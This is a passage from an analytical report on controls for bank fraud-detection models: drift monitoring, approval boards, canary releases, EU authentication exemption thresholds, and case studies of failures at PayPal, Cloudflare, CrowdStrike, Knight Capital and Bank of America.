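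The method raises an alarm when even a cautious estimate of the error rate exceeds the original rate by more than a set tolerance. The chance of any false alarm stays below a chosen level, such as 5%, however long monitoring lasts. Ordinary daily tests at the 5% level would have a 79% chance of at least one false alarm within 30 days.

The method tracks the average error since monitoring began, so it reacts slowly when a fraud model starts to fail after a long period of working well. If a model works well for 300 days and its error rate then jumps by five points, the average takes another 75 days to rise by one point. A bank could restart the monitoring every month, but the guarantee would then cover only one month at a time. Zhang and colleagues tested the method on images, language models and telecommunications signals, not on payments.

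A bank also needs to know whether an alarm was caused by a change among its customers or a fault in its own systems. The method in *Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift* (Leest, Gerostathopoulos and colleagues, 2026) reproduces each change on older data whose labels are known. If the 24-hour payment count has started to arrive as zero for 10% of cards, the bank can set it to zero for 10% of cards in July's payments and score those payments again. If recall falls from 70% to 66%, the bank can estimate that repairing the feed would recover about four percentage points. In tests with simulated faults, separating the two causes generally gave better estimates of the model's current performance and the gain from a repair. The method works only while today's frauds resemble July's, so it can't detect a new kind of attack.

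### A monitoring plan for the example bank

No single measure detects every fault, so the bank needs several, each with a named person responsible for it and a planned first response. The limits below are examples.

| How often | What the bank watches | Alarm | Who is told | First response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Every minute | Late or missing scores | More than 0.1% for three minutes | Engineer on call | Switch to the fallback |
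| Every minute | Blank or zero values in each main input | Twice the usual share | Engineer on call | Repair the feed, use the fallback if the input is vital |
| Every hour | Blocked payments and frozen accounts | 50% above or below the same hour in recent weeks | Fraud duty manager | Send texts instead of blocking, roll back if there was a release |
| Every day | Share of payments in the top score band, by product | 25% above or below the same weekday | Model owner | Phone a sample of customers that day |
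| Every day | Flags matched against actions taken | Any unexplained gap | Operations manager | Carry out or reverse the actions |
| Every day | Calls to 2% of customers with flagged payments | Less than 4% or more than 9% are fraud | Model owner | Change the threshold, add specialists |
| Every day | Fraud reports on payments made 30 days earlier | Weekly average up by 15% | Head of fraud and validators | Lower payment limits, write new rules, retrain |
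| Every month | Recall and false positives by customer group, length of freezes | Recall down by three points | Model risk committee | Restrict the model's use or replace it |

A fault at Bank of America left flagged accounts unfrozen for two months. No drift alarm could have caught it, because the filter was still flagging accounts as usual. The bank would have caught it by checking whether flagged accounts were being frozen.

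The two daily measures of fraud work best together. If recall fell from 70% to 60%, missed frauds would rise from 1,500 to 2,000 a day. With delays like Ant International's, customers would report about 1,320 of those within 30 days, compared with 990 before, a difference too large to be chance. But the same rise would occur if recall stayed at 70% and criminals made a third more attempts. The bank could use the phone calls to tell which had happened. Frauds among the flagged payments would fall from 3,500 to 3,000 a day if recall had dropped, but rise to about 4,700 if attempts had increased. A 2% sample of flagged payments would contain about 60 frauds if recall had dropped and 93 if attempts had increased.

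The reports still arrive a month late, but the bank can gain time by watching the earliest ones. *Adaptive Fraud Detection System Using Dynamic Risk Features* (Mao, Liu and colleagues, 2018) plots the fraud rate known at the time and the final rate for one of Microsoft's business partners. The early rate was too low but followed the same trend. Human reviewers make decisions within minutes or hours, but only on the payments they review.

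The right response depends on the cause. Rolling back to the older model helps if a new release caused the problem, but not if both versions use the same broken feed. It also doesn't help against a new kind of fraud, which the older model is even less able to detect. In that case, the bank can lower the threshold or the payment limit for the affected type of payment and send more cases to specialists while it writes a rule. If specialists are already at capacity, lowering the payment limit is often the better first step.

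The bank has to design its fallback in advance. If the model is down for an hour and the bank lets every payment through, about 146 frauds that the model would have caught succeed, costing roughly €29,000 at the €200 a fraud assumed earlier. Refusing all 417,000 payments would cost about €2 million at €5 each. This helps explain why, as Mao and colleagues note, online shops generally approve a payment when the fraud check times out. A simple fallback rule, such as stopping only large purchases at shops where the card has never been used, is worthwhile only if at least about one in 40 of the payments it stops is fraudulent. A stricter rule becomes easier to justify the longer the outage lasts, because criminals will notice that their payments are succeeding.

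The bank should also test the fallback rule each month by using it for a small share of payments. Otherwise it may discover during an outage that the rule depends on the same database as the model. The engineer on call needs authority to switch to the rule without a meeting.

### A fraud rate with legal consequences

EU banks must normally apply strong customer authentication to online payments, confirming the customer's identity with two independent elements, such as a password and a phone. Under Delegated Regulation 2018/389, a bank may skip this for a payment that its real-time risk analysis rates as low-risk, but only if its monitored fraud rate is low enough.

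| Payments up to | Maximum fraud rate, cards | Maximum fraud rate, credit transfers |
|---|---|---|
| €100 | 0.13% | 0.015% |
| €250 | 0.06% | 0.01% |
| €500 | 0.01% | 0.005% |

The fraud rate is the value of fraudulent remote payments divided by the value of all remote payments of the same type, over a rolling 90 days. If the rate exceeds the maximum, the bank must immediately tell its supervisor and explain how it will bring the rate down. If the rate stays above the maximum for two quarters in a row, the bank must stop using the exemption for that range of amounts. It may use the exemption again only after the rate has been at or below the maximum for a quarter.

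Suppose half of the example bank's payments are online, with an average value of €110, and all the fraud it misses is online. At a recall of 70%, it misses €27 million of fraud a quarter out of €49.5 billion in online payments, a rate of 0.055%, so it may use the exemption for card payments up to €250. If recall falls below 67%, the rate passes 0.06%. After two such quarters, customers would have to authenticate more of their purchases between €100 and €250, and some would give up on the purchase. The bank therefore has a commercial reason to act well before the deadline.

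Unlike the PSI, the trigger responds to actual harm, but it is slow. A bank can exceed the maximum for six months before it loses the exemption, and late fraud reports lengthen the delay. The rate also excludes wrongly blocked customers, so a bank could lower it by blocking far more genuine payments. It can rise because criminals attack more often, even if the model has not got worse.

The new EU payments regulation hasn't changed these rates yet. The Council adopted its position on the text by 27 votes to 0 on 29 October 2026, but the regulation still needed a second reading in Parliament before it could become law (Berryman, 2026, *Two EU sites, two clocks*). The maximum rates could change when new technical standards on authentication, fraud statistics and exemption criteria arrive. Sartor and Orban (2026), in *Payment Services Regulation (PSR) in 2026*, expect those standards 12 months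 after the regulation enters into force.

Most of the regulation will apply 21 months after it enters into force. In April, Clifford Chance (2026) expected these rules to start applying in the first half of 2028. That would have required entry into force by the end of September 2026, so autumn 2028 now looks like the earliest date.

### Counting the harmful changes that alarms miss

Banks could use their years of stored scores, inputs and fraud reports to measure how many harmful changes their alarms miss. A bank could replay its alarms month by month, using only the data it had at the time, and list the months in which an alarm would have sounded. It could then use the complete fraud reports to list the months in which the model let through much more fraud than before, and compare the two lists.

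If the 13 banks in the ECB's workshops each did this for 12 months, they would have 156 months to compare. If fraud rose sharply in 20 of those months and the alarms sounded in only 8 of them, the alarms would have missed 60%, and the true share missed would probably be between 36% and 81%. The banks could use the other 136 months to measure how often the alarms sounded when fraud had not risen sharply, which Mastercard's experiment could not measure.

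A bank can't tell from old records whether its model got weaker or criminals got busier, because the records don't include reliable labels for blocked payments. If it starts phoning a random sample of flagged customers now, it could tell the difference for future months. The replay would also need the alarm limits the bank used at the time. If the bank chose new limits after seeing which months were bad, the alarms would look better than they were.

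## Do approvals and small releases reduce failed changes?

Alarms detect a bad change only after it has reached customers. Validators hope to stop it earlier by reviewing it, and release engineers hope to do so by releasing changes in small steps. The best data on how often changes fail covers all kinds of technology, and fraud models are a tiny part of it.

### A million changes at UK financial firms

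The Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which regulates how UK financial firms treat customers and markets, received reports of almost 1,000 serious incidents in 2019. Firms blamed 17% of them on changes to technology. The regulator then asked 23 firms (eight retail, eight wholesale and seven insurers) for 18 measures each, such as how many changes they made that year and how many caused an incident. Four more firms provided their full logs. The FCA's *Implementing Technology Change* (2021) covers more than a million changes.

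| Type of change | Number in 2019 | Share that caused an incident |
|---|---|---|
| All changes | Over 1 million | 1.6% |
| Major changes (high risk or high impact) | Nearly 68,000 | 3.8% |
| Emergency changes | Over 33,000 | 1.5% |

The major changes led to 2,600 incidents. These changes usually needed approval from a change advisory board, a committee that assesses and schedules changes. The boards approved more than 90% of the major changes they reviewed, and some boards rejected none all year.

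Change caused 7.4% of the incidents that customers noticed but 24% of those that firms classed as high-severity. The FCA concluded that failed changes can do more damage than other faults. Part of the gap could also arise because firms investigate serious incidents more thoroughly and are therefore more likely to trace them to a change.

The FCA scored each firm on its incidents per change, how severe and how long the incidents were, and whether customers noticed them. It grouped firms with similar scores, looked for shared traits and used regression to estimate relationships. Firms that made smaller, more frequent releases did better, as did firms that had kept the same governance arrangements for more than a year and firms with less old technology.

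With 23 firms, a correlation has to exceed about 0.41 to be significant at the usual 5% level, and if the analysts checked 20 unrelated traits, one would pass by chance on average. Firms that used DevOps methods for more of their work had slightly more failures. These methods merge development and operations teams and usually speed up releases. The FCA drew no firm conclusion from this result because the sample was small, but it was less cautious about its finding in favour of frequent releases, which comes from the same sample.

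The review also contains almost no direct evidence about fraud models. The average firm made 35,000 changes in the year, so monthly releases of a new fraud model would have made up about one in 3,000 of its changes. Firms also counted an incident only when a service stopped or got worse, or one of its components failed, so a new model that ran smoothly but missed 500 more frauds a day might never have led to an incident report.

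### Boards that approve nearly everything

Firms send changes to approval boards because the changes are risky, so we would expect them to fail more often than others even if the boards helped. Critics of the boards point out that major changes got the most review and still failed more than twice as often as changes in general, but this doesn't show that the boards are ineffective.

The approval rate settles little either. Suppose two boards each see 1,000 major changes and reject 80.

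| | Useful board | Useless board |
|---|---|---|
| Changes proposed | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Changes that would cause an incident | 80 | 38 |
| Changes rejected | 80 | 80 |
| Faulty changes among those rejected | 45 | 3 |
| Changes approved | 920 | 920 |
| Faulty changes among those approved | 35 | 35 |
| Failure rate of approved changes | 3.8% | 3.8% |

The useful board prevents 45 incidents, while the useless one does no better than choosing at random. Both approve 92% of changes and have the failure rate that the FCA found. Only the number of faulty proposals differs, and no firm knows that number because firms don't run the changes they reject.

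A board might also help without rejecting anything. Developers who know that they will face questions may test more carefully, or drop a weak proposal before the meeting. The board may ask for another test and approve the change a week later. The FCA suggested that many boards act as "flight control", which keeps changes from colliding but doesn't check their quality. That could still be useful, though it's not the effective challenge expected under model risk guidance. A bank could tell which role its board plays by recording how many proposals the board amended and why. It would be hard to defend a board that had neither rejected nor amended anything in a year.

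Emergency changes failed no more often than other changes, even though firms shortened the usual checks. This is weak evidence against review, because the FCA noted that an incident was often already open when a firm made an emergency change, so staff may not have recorded new problems separately. Many emergency changes probably also restore an earlier version, which is safer than installing something new.

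The link between long-standing governance and fewer failed changes may exist because firms are likely to replace their procedures after a string of failures. If new governance itself causes failures, however, banks that rewrote their model rules after the US agencies changed their guidance in April 2026 should expect a difficult first year.

### Why small releases look good on paper

Measuring failures as a share of releases favours firms that release often, even if customers face the same number of faults. Suppose a bank makes 1,000 small edits to its systems in a year and ten are faulty. If it releases each edit separately, ten of 1,000 releases fail, or 1%. If it releases the edits in batches of ten, nine or ten of the 100 releases will contain a fault, so the failure rate is nearly 10%.

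The FCA's score also included the severity and length of incidents, so this can't explain the whole result. Small releases may well shorten incidents. Engineers know what to undo when a release contains only one edit, but with ten they have to search for the faulty one and withdraw nine good edits along with it.

But the firms that released often also differed in other ways. Of those that deployed changes at least weekly, 78% had mostly or fully automated deployment and 89% used microservices, which are small parts of a system that engineers can replace one at a time. They also had less old technology. A bank that copied only the weekly schedule, while keeping manual testing and a 30-year-old core system, might have more failed changes.

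A fraud model is also harder to change in small steps than ordinary software, because retraining can alter every tree at once. Participants in the FCA's workshops said major changes fail more often because firms can't break them into smaller pieces. A bank can make each change smaller by retraining more often, or by releasing a new model first and moving its thresholds later. A canary release instead limits the damage by exposing few customers to a change that may be large, so evidence that frequent releases go well doesn't show that canary releases work.

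### Surveys of software teams

The most cited research on approvals comes from DevOps Research and Assessment (DORA), a programme that Google Cloud took over in 2018. It is unrelated to the EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act, which has the same acronym. The programme surveyed software professionals about how their teams work and how often their changes fail.

DORA's *Accelerate* (2019) compared a light, clearly understood approval process with a formal one, in which an outside board or senior manager must approve significant changes. Respondents with a formal process were 2.6 times more likely to be in the lowest-performing group. The researchers found no evidence that formal approval was associated with fewer failed changes.

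The 2.6 figure is weaker evidence against approvals than it seems, because DORA's performance groups combined speed and stability. Two of the four traditional measures were how often a team releases and how long a change takes to reach users (RedMonk, 2025). A two-week approval would lower a team's rank on those measures even if it prevented every failure.

The result on failed changes is more relevant. It matches the 2018 book by the programme's founders, which Team Topologies' *When DORA metrics meet governance in banking* quotes. The book reported that external approval had no correlation with the change fail rate, and called it worse than having no approval process. The 2019 report also states that earlier research had found heavy approval "negatively correlated with change failure rates", which would mean that heavier approval went with fewer failures. This is probably a mistake, given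 the book and the rest of the passage.

DORA argues that approvals slow releases, so teams save up changes and release them in larger, riskier batches. Its survey data supported this explanation. If larger batches cause more failures but approval has no overall link with failures, reviews might be catching some faults while the delays create others. It isn't possible to tell from the survey whether this is happening or reviews simply have no effect.

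Failed changes may also be a cause of strict approvals, since DORA itself observed that organisations often add approvals after bad releases. A team with fragile software would then have both a strict approval board and many failures, and a survey taken at one moment could make the board look useless, or even harmful, when it had helped.

The researchers recommended replacing outside approval with review by a teammate plus automated checks. This seems sensible for changes to a bank's rules and settings, but the advice applies less well to model validation. A change board typically decides from a written request, often in minutes, while a validator may spend weeks rebuilding a model's inputs to look for leaked data.

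DORA also found that respondents who clearly understood how to get a change approved were 1.8 times more likely to be in the top group. A bank can improve this understanding without abolishing approvals, for example by publishing which changes need which review and how long each review takes.

### The latest failure rates

DORA's *State of AI-assisted Software Development* (2025) asked nearly 5,000 people what percentage of their changes degraded service and needed a fix. In the report's first version, only 8.5% of respondents answered 2% or less, while about 38% answered more than 16%. The estimates are far above the FCA's figure, and above the 4% benchmark that the software-measurement company DX uses in *State of AI impact in engineering*.

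| Source | What counts as a failure | Typical rate |
|---|---|---|
| FCA, 2019 | An incident that the firm traced to the change | 1.6% |
| DX | Change failure rate, industry benchmark | 4% |
| DORA, 2025 | Degraded service that needed a fix, as respondents estimated it | Between 8% and 16% (median) |

Financial firms may be more careful, but the failure rates aren't comparable enough to show it. The FCA's total includes routine, pre-approved changes that rarely fail and that a software team may not count as releases. A bank could lower its failure rate, and so look safer, by logging more trivial changes.

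The 2025 report sorts teams into seven types, partly by their speed and stability. It calls the trade-off between the two a myth because two of the types, about 40% of respondents, were both fast and stable. Another 15% were stable but slow, and 11% released regularly but had unstable systems. These results show that a team can be both fast and stable, but not that a slow team could speed up without more failures.

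RedMonk reports that the change failure rate was consistently an outlier among DORA's measures, so in 2024 DORA added a second measure of instability, the share of releases that a team makes only to fix a problem in live use. DORA also moved recovery time from its stability measures to its speed measures. Earlier claims that fast teams were also stable therefore rested partly on a measure that DORA now counts as speed.

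Artificial intelligence has made the question more urgent by increasing the number of changes. Google Cloud (2025), summarising the same survey, reported that teams using more AI still had less stable releases, and that more changes without strong testing lead to instability. Faros' *AI Engineering Report 2026* (2026), which uses data from companies' development systems rather than a survey, finds more output but lower quality at every later stage of the work. Faros sells tools for measuring engineering teams, so it has a reason to find a problem, but records of actual work are better evidence than people's impressions of it.

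DX found that organisations in financial services and traditional industries were the slowest at producing changes and reported the highest software quality. This fits a trade-off between speed and quality, though the quality figure reflects people's own opinions.

DORA is unlikely to settle these points soon. *DORA Is Pausing the Survey* (Circei, 2026) reports that the programme cancelled its 2026 survey and is moving towards observing teams directly. Committees can't keep up with the volume of changes at the most automated companies. Anthropic merged about 2,500 code changes a day in May 2026 and more than 30,000 a day by September (Coelho, 2026, *Anthropic Scion, Google Leaving DORA, and more with Jennifer Riggins*). At ten minutes each, reviewing 30,000 changes would take 625 people a full working day. No bank's fraud team makes nearly that many changes, but a team that lets AI write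 its fraud rules will soon have more proposals than a committee can read in a weekly meeting.

### Staged release at Microsoft

In 2020, Microsoft published unusually detailed figures on staged release at Azure, its cloud computing business, which was then making more than 300 software deployments a day. Each update went first to a staging area, then to canary machines, a pilot group, a lightly used region and busier regions, and finally to the rest of the world in two halves.

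Li, Cheng and colleagues (2020), in *Gandalf*, describe the program that decided whether each rollout could continue. It worked in three steps:

1. It looked for unusual numbers of faults, such as crashes or failed requests.
2. It worked out which update was to blame, by checking whether the faults began soon after an update and were concentrated on the machines that had received it. It discounted faults of a kind that had already occurred before the update.
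3. It judged whether the damage was serious enough to stop the rollout.

A fast version of the program compared the hour before an update with the hour after it. A slower version looked at 30 days, because some faults appear late. In one case, an update to network software seemed fine when it reached the canary machines, but they began crashing a day later because the update script had missed one version of the hardware. Another fault appeared late in a rollout, in only one French region, and the program stopped the rollout after three customer subscriptions had been affected.

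Over eight months, the program caught 155 critical failures early in updates to the machines that run customers' software. Its precision was 92.4%, or about 13 false alarms if those 155 were all of its correct alarms. The team reports 100% recall, meaning that no bad rollout caused a high-impact outage, so smaller faults may have slipped through. The team also reports that the program blocked 99.2% of bad rollouts before they entered production.

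The figures for Azure's management services are not quite consistent. The team reports 94.9% precision and 99.8% recall, with two false alarms and two missed faults across more than 1,200 regional deployments. Two false alarms at that precision imply 37 correct ones (37 ÷ 39 is 94.9%). With two missed faults, recall is also 37 ÷ 39, so the program caught about 95% of bad updates, which is still very good. The 99.8% looks like the share of all deployments in which the program missed nothing.

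This is strong evidence that a staged release can expose bad updates while few customers have them. It doesn't show how many outages the stages prevented, because Microsoft had no comparison group without staged releases. The updates had also passed other checks first. Microsoft Azure's *Advancing safe deployment with AIOps* lists tests before release, a safe-deployment policy and local monitoring alongside the program.

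For a bank, what matters most is how quickly a fault shows up. Most catastrophic faults at Azure appeared within an hour of the update. Late scores, blank inputs and a surge of flags from a new fraud model would appear about as quickly, so a bank can reasonably expect the same benefit for those problems, but not for missed fraud. Microsoft's second step is easier for a bank, which can compare the canary customers with a random control group instead of guessing which of many updates caused a fault.

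### Validation and bank losses

None of these figures measures model validation, and a bank's loss records are poor evidence of its effect. The Basel Committee, which sets international banking standards, sorts operational losses by type of event. If a faulty update cuts the example bank's recall by ten percentage points, the bank loses another €100,000 a day and records it as external fraud, just as it would if criminals had attacked more often. Compensation for wrongly frozen accounts goes in a different category.

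Comparing banks that validate their models thoroughly with other banks has a second problem, similar to the one with approval boards. Supervisors put the most pressure on banks that have had trouble, so the banks with the most thorough validation may also have the worst history of losses.

The April 2026 change in US guidance allows a better comparison. Researchers could compare how fraud losses and complaints about frozen accounts changed from 2025 to 2027 at banks just above and just below its $30 billion threshold. If validation prevents losses, banks below the threshold that cut it back should do worse. The comparison would be fairly weak, because few banks are close to the threshold and those above it also got looser rules. Banks would also have to report how much validation they did, because otherwise a finding of no difference could mean that they hadn't changed it.

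### Randomising the review

A bank could directly test whether approvals reduce failed changes by randomly assigning changes to different reviews. The trial could start with changes to fraud rules, thresholds and reference data, which are frequent and usually easy to reverse. Every change would get a teammate's review, automated checks and a staged release. A random half would also need a committee's approval. New types of model, and anything that can freeze an account, would stay out of the trial and keep their full review.

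If 4% of changes fail without the committee and 2% fail with it, a bank needs about 1,140 changes in each group to detect the difference, by the formula used earlier for live trials. One bank making 20 changes a week would take more than two years. The 13 banks in the European Central Bank's workshops could together finish in about nine weeks if each made 20 changes a week.

The analysts should count every proposal under its assigned review route, including those the committee rejected, and add up the harm from failed changes and from delays. At €200 a fraud, each day's delay to a rule that would have stopped 100 frauds a day costs €20,000. Assigning the route at random only after a developer submits a change prevents teams from steering weak proposals to the easier review. However, every developer then faces the same chance of committee review, so the analysts can't measure whether it deters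 weak proposals. To measure deterrence, some banks could announce the route for a whole quarter in advance and compare the quality of what developers submit.

The same banks could test release size by releasing changes one at a time in some months and in bundles in others, in random order. They should compare total harm per month, because comparing failures per release would automatically favour small releases.

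Banks release new models too rarely for this kind of trial. If each of the 13 banks released one a month, they would need more than 14 years to collect 2,280 releases. A bank can instead copy old model updates and plant faults in them, such as a dispute count that includes later disputes or a 24-hour payment count stuck at zero. It would mix 40 faulty updates with 40 clean ones and send all 80 through each route separately: a teammate, an independent validator, the automated checks and a shadow run on recorded traffic. Forty faulty updates are enough to distinguish a route that finds 60% of the faults from one that finds 30%.

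If an independent review takes a week, the validators' share would cost about €260,000 at the €150,000 a year assumed earlier. No customer would be at risk. The bank would learn which faults each route misses and how many clean updates each one wrongly holds up. It would have to choose the faults from its own past incidents, because validators would mostly list the kinds they already know how to find.

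## Which recorded failures would these controls have caught?

Nobody has run those trials, so the next best evidence is the record of systems that failed in use. For each failure, we can ask whether a validator, a shadow run, a canary release, a monitor or a better remedy for customers would have stopped or shortened it. Six well-documented failures are relevant, but none is a confirmed case of a machine-learning fraud model failing inside a bank.

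| Failure | Did it happen at a bank? | Did a detection model fail? |
|---|---|---|
| PayPal, August 2025 | Partly: PayPal's European arm has a banking licence, and German banks blocked its payments | Fraud screening failed, but the cause isn't public |
| Cloudflare, November 2025 | No, an internet infrastructure company | A machine-learning model that detects bots received a faulty input file |
| CrowdStrike, July 2024 | No, a security company, though banks use its product | Detection rules failed, not machine learning |
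| Knight Capital, August 2012 | No, a stockbroker | No, software that sends share orders |
| Bank of America, 2020–2021 | Yes | A filter of three fixed indicators |
| Wells Fargo, 2011–2016 | Yes | Automated flags, which employees then acted on |

No bank appears to have published its own account of a fraud model that failed in 2025 or 2026. Banks have little reason to tell criminals when bank defences weren't working. Outsiders learned the details of Bank of America's filter only from an enforcement order issued nearly two years after the bank introduced the filter.

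### A fraud screen that stopped working

When a German customer pays with PayPal, the company often collects the money by direct debit from the customer's bank account. It normally screens these debits for fraud before sending them to the banks. In August 2025 the screening failed completely or largely, according to the newspaper Süddeutsche Zeitung, which did not identify its sources. Business Recorder's *German banks halted 10 billion euros in PayPal payments on fraud concerns* reports that banks noticed millions of suspicious debits and stopped PayPal's payments on Monday 25 August. TechRadar's *PayPal glitch triggers chaos as European banks freeze ‘billions’ in transactions* names DZ Bank, Bayerische Landesbank and Hessische Landesbank among them, and reports that merchants had to wait for their money. The banks lifted their blocks two days later, according to Frank on Fraud's *Paypal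 Fraud Glitch* (2025).

PayPal confirmed only a "temporary service interruption" that had affected certain transactions and was over. it-daily's *PayPal glitch leads to banks blocking billions in direct debits* reports that the savings banks' association also confirmed the incident. The newspaper's figure of more than €10 billion is less certain. A banking source told Reuters that the sum was between hundreds of millions and billions. At an average of €50 each, €10 billion would be 200 million debits, more than two for every resident of Germany, so the lower part of that range looks more plausible.

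Without a published cause, it is impossible to say whether shadow running or a canary release would have helped. Both test a change, and PayPal has not said that it changed anything. Independent validation would not have helped if the model was sound but wasn't running.

Monitoring should have caught it almost at once. The example bank handles 4,000 payments in 35 seconds and normally flags about one in 187, so the chance of seeing no flags in that time is about one in two billion. PayPal's normal flag rate isn't public, but any large company that counts its flags can notice when they stop. A partial failure is harder to spot because the count falls without reaching zero.

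An alarm is useful only if something then stops the payments. Card payments need an answer within milliseconds, but companies send direct debits to banks in batches, usually at least a day before the money moves. Requiring a screening result for every debit before a batch left would have delayed some merchants' money by a few hours. The banks' blanket block also delayed merchants' money, and it stopped sound payments along with the bad ones. A bank that can't tell which debits went unscreened has a decent reason to stop them all for a few hours. After that, it could release debits of ordinary size from customers who use PayPal every week. EU law lets customers reclaim a direct debit within eight weeks without giving a reason, so any mistakes would have been fairly easy to undo.

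### A faulty file at Cloudflare

The clearest example of a model failing because of its inputs comes from outside finance. Cloudflare, whose network sits between websites and their visitors, uses a machine-learning model to score how likely each request is to come from a bot. Its customers use the scores to decide whom to block. The model depends on a file that lists its inputs. Because attackers change their methods quickly, Cloudflare regenerates the file every few minutes and sends it to its whole network.

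Cloudflare (2025) published a detailed account of the failure on the day it happened, 18 November 2025. At 11:05 UTC, engineers changed the access permissions in a database. The change made more tables visible to the query that builds the file, so the query began to return duplicate rows. The software had room for 200 inputs, and the model normally used about 60. When a file with more than 200 arrived, the newer version of Cloudflare's traffic software crashed and visitors saw error pages. (Cloudflare describes the file as doubling in size, but growing from 60 inputs to more than 200 would mean that it more than tripled.)

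The older version of Cloudflare's software kept running but gave every request a score of zero, which marks a bot, so customers who blocked bots also blocked real people. At a bank, where a low score means a safe payment, the same fault would let every payment through without an error message. In three hours, the length of Cloudflare's main outage, the example bank would miss about 440 extra frauds and lose about €88,000.

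A conventional validation would probably have missed the fault, since the model was the same as the day before. A validator would have found it only by feeding the live software an oversized or duplicated list of inputs, similar to the extreme-value tests that the US agencies recommended for models. A simple form of shadow running, in which each new file is loaded into an idle copy of the software, would have caught the fault because the copy would have crashed within seconds. Sending the file to 1% of machines first would also have exposed it. Five minutes of such testing would have delayed every file by about one refresh cycle, a small delay even for a company that needs fast updates. The test would have had to check the scores as well as look for crashes, because the older software did not crash.

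Cloudflare did stage one change, the database permissions, and that made matters worse. Engineers updated the database a part at a time, while a query ran every five minutes to produce a file for the whole network. The file was bad if the query ran on an updated part and good if it ran on an old one. Cloudflare's service kept failing and recovering, which made the engineers suspect an attack, and the company's separately hosted status page happened to go down at the same time. The staging limited how much of the database had changed, but not how many customers a bad file could reach. A bank that upgrades its merchant table server by server could make the same mistake if all its payments use whichever copy responds first.

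An automated test detected the problem at 11:31, three minutes after the first errors reached customers' visitors, but Cloudflare took until 14:24 to find the cause and stop sending out new files. Six minutes later, a known good file was in place worldwide and most services had recovered. Diagnosis took up nearly all of the outage. A standing rule to restore the last good version of every automatically generated file when errors surge, before anyone knows the cause, could have made the outage much shorter. Cloudflare's list of improvements includes adding more switches for turning off a single feature across the network and checking its own files as strictly as files from users.

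### The input that no test used at CrowdStrike

CrowdStrike sells security software that runs on its customers' computers and looks for signs of an attack. On 19 July 2024 it sent out an update that crashed Windows machines around the world. Cybersecurity Help's *CrowdStrike publishes final root cause analysis of Falcon Sensor outages* lists banking among the affected industries. The update contained detection rules, which the company keeps separate from its machine-learning models, so it resembles a change to a bank's fraud rules or reference data more than a new fraud model.

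The fault dated from February, when CrowdStrike released a new type of rule whose written definition listed 21 inputs, while the code that fed the rules supplied only 20. Nobody noticed the mismatch because every test told the program to accept anything in the 21st field, so it never read that value. CrowdStrike released four sets of rules with the same setting between March and April, and they worked normally. One of the rules released on 19 July was the first to check the 21st value, which made the program read past the end of its list and crash Windows.

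CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024) reports that a checking program passed the new rules because it compared them with a written definition that was wrong. Even a fully qualified validator with no connection to a bank's developers will confirm their error if both work from the same wrong description of the inputs. Running the new rule through the live code with a real value in every field provides separate evidence, which is more useful here than a separate validator. CrowdStrike now runs this test for each new type of rule.

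A test on an isolated machine would have caught the fault. Shadow running on customers' own machines would not have been safe, because the program runs in the core of the operating system and would have crashed them even if nobody acted on its results. A bank that runs a shadow model on the same servers as the live one takes a similar but smaller risk.

A canary release would very probably have caught the fault too. CrowdStrike staged its software releases, starting with its own staff and then early adopters, and let customers stay one or two versions behind. According to CrowdStrike's *Preliminary Post Incident Review (PIR)* (2024), rule updates were handled differently, with the company relying on a successful earlier test and the checking program instead of a staged rollout. It has since added stages, with a waiting period at each. However, a canary release can miss a hidden fault. The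 four earlier sets of rules ran on customers' machines for weeks without trouble, even though the mismatch was already there.

CrowdStrike withdrew the update after 78 minutes. Faster monitoring would have protected machines that hadn't yet received it, but withdrawing the update could not restore those that had already crashed. Ten days later, about 99% of the Windows machines were back online. Rolling back a fraud model likewise does not unfreeze the bank accounts it has already frozen.

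### The eighth server at Knight Capital

Knight Capital was a US stockbroker that handled about 10% of trading in listed US shares. The fullest account of its failure is *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), a settled order from the US Securities and Exchange Commission. The firm neither admitted nor denied the order's findings.

Knight was preparing its order router, the program that splits customers' orders and sends the pieces to stock exchanges, for a new trading scheme that began on 1 August 2012. The new code reused a switch that had activated a function Knight stopped using in 2003 but never deleted. From 27 July, Knight installed the new code on a few servers a day, but a technician missed one of the eight. When orders for the new scheme arrived on 1 August, seven servers handled them correctly. On the eighth, the switch activated the old function, which no longer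 counted the shares it had already bought or sold. Knight had moved the counting step elsewhere in 2005 and never retested the old function.

Knight's eighth server turned 212 customer orders into more than 4 million trades in about 45 minutes, and the firm lost over $460 million. The SEC (2013) announced a $12 million penalty.

This was a staged installation but not a canary release, because none of the new code handled live orders for the scheme until 1 August, when all of it did. A real canary on one randomly chosen server would have had a seven-in-eight chance of missing the fault, because seven of the eight servers were sound. The SEC proposed a much simpler remedy, a written procedure for a second person to check the installation. A bank can do better by sending the same test payments to every server and comparing the scores, since a second person checking a list can skip the same line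 as the first.

Monitoring could have caught the failure at two points. Before the market opened at 9:30, a system at Knight sent 97 automatic e-mails, starting at 8:01, that named the router and the disabled function. Knight had not intended these messages as alerts, and staff generally did not read them. Once trading began, the unwanted shares built up in an account with a $2 million limit. No automatic control enforced the limit, and the screen that staff had to watch didn't display it. If the losses had built up evenly, a control that cut off the router after one minute would have prevented 98% of them. Monzo's rate limits are controls of this kind.

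Knight's rollback made the failure worse. Engineers removed the new code from the seven correctly updated servers while orders carrying the reused switch were still arriving, so those servers started running the old function too. A bank would make a similar mistake if it restored last month's model but kept this month's thresholds.

### The failures set against the controls

In the table, "yes" means that a control of ordinary quality would probably have prevented the failure or greatly shortened it.

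| Failure | Independent validation | Shadow running | Canary release | Monitoring | Customer remedies |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PayPal | Unlikely, if the screen wasn't running | Only if a change caused it | Only if a change caused it | Yes, with an automatic hold | Partly: release ordinary debits sooner |
| Cloudflare | Only with an oversized test file | Yes, in an idle copy | Yes | Partly: detection took 3 minutes, diagnosis nearly 3 hours | Partly: let traffic through unscored |
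| CrowdStrike | Only with real values in every field | Yes, on isolated machines | Yes | Partly: machines that had crashed stayed down | No |
| Knight Capital | Yes, a second check of each server | Yes, if it covered all eight servers | Probably not | Yes, with an automatic stop | No, the firm bore the main loss |
| Bank of America | Yes, if managers had acted on it | Yes, beside the investigators | Partly: fewer customers harmed | Yes, counting refusals that proved wrong | Yes |
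| Wells Fargo | Partly, if it covered the use of the flags | No | No, it was a long-standing practice | Yes, timing the freezes | Yes |

Bank of America already had something close to the results of a shadow run in its files, because it had reversed more than 11,000 Californian refunds on the basis of the filter after its staff had investigated the claims. A validator would have treated each reversal as a disagreement between the filter and a trained person, and checked a sample to see which was right. The "yes" under validation is conditional because the bank had already decided that detailed reviews were unmanageable, so it might have ignored a validator's report.

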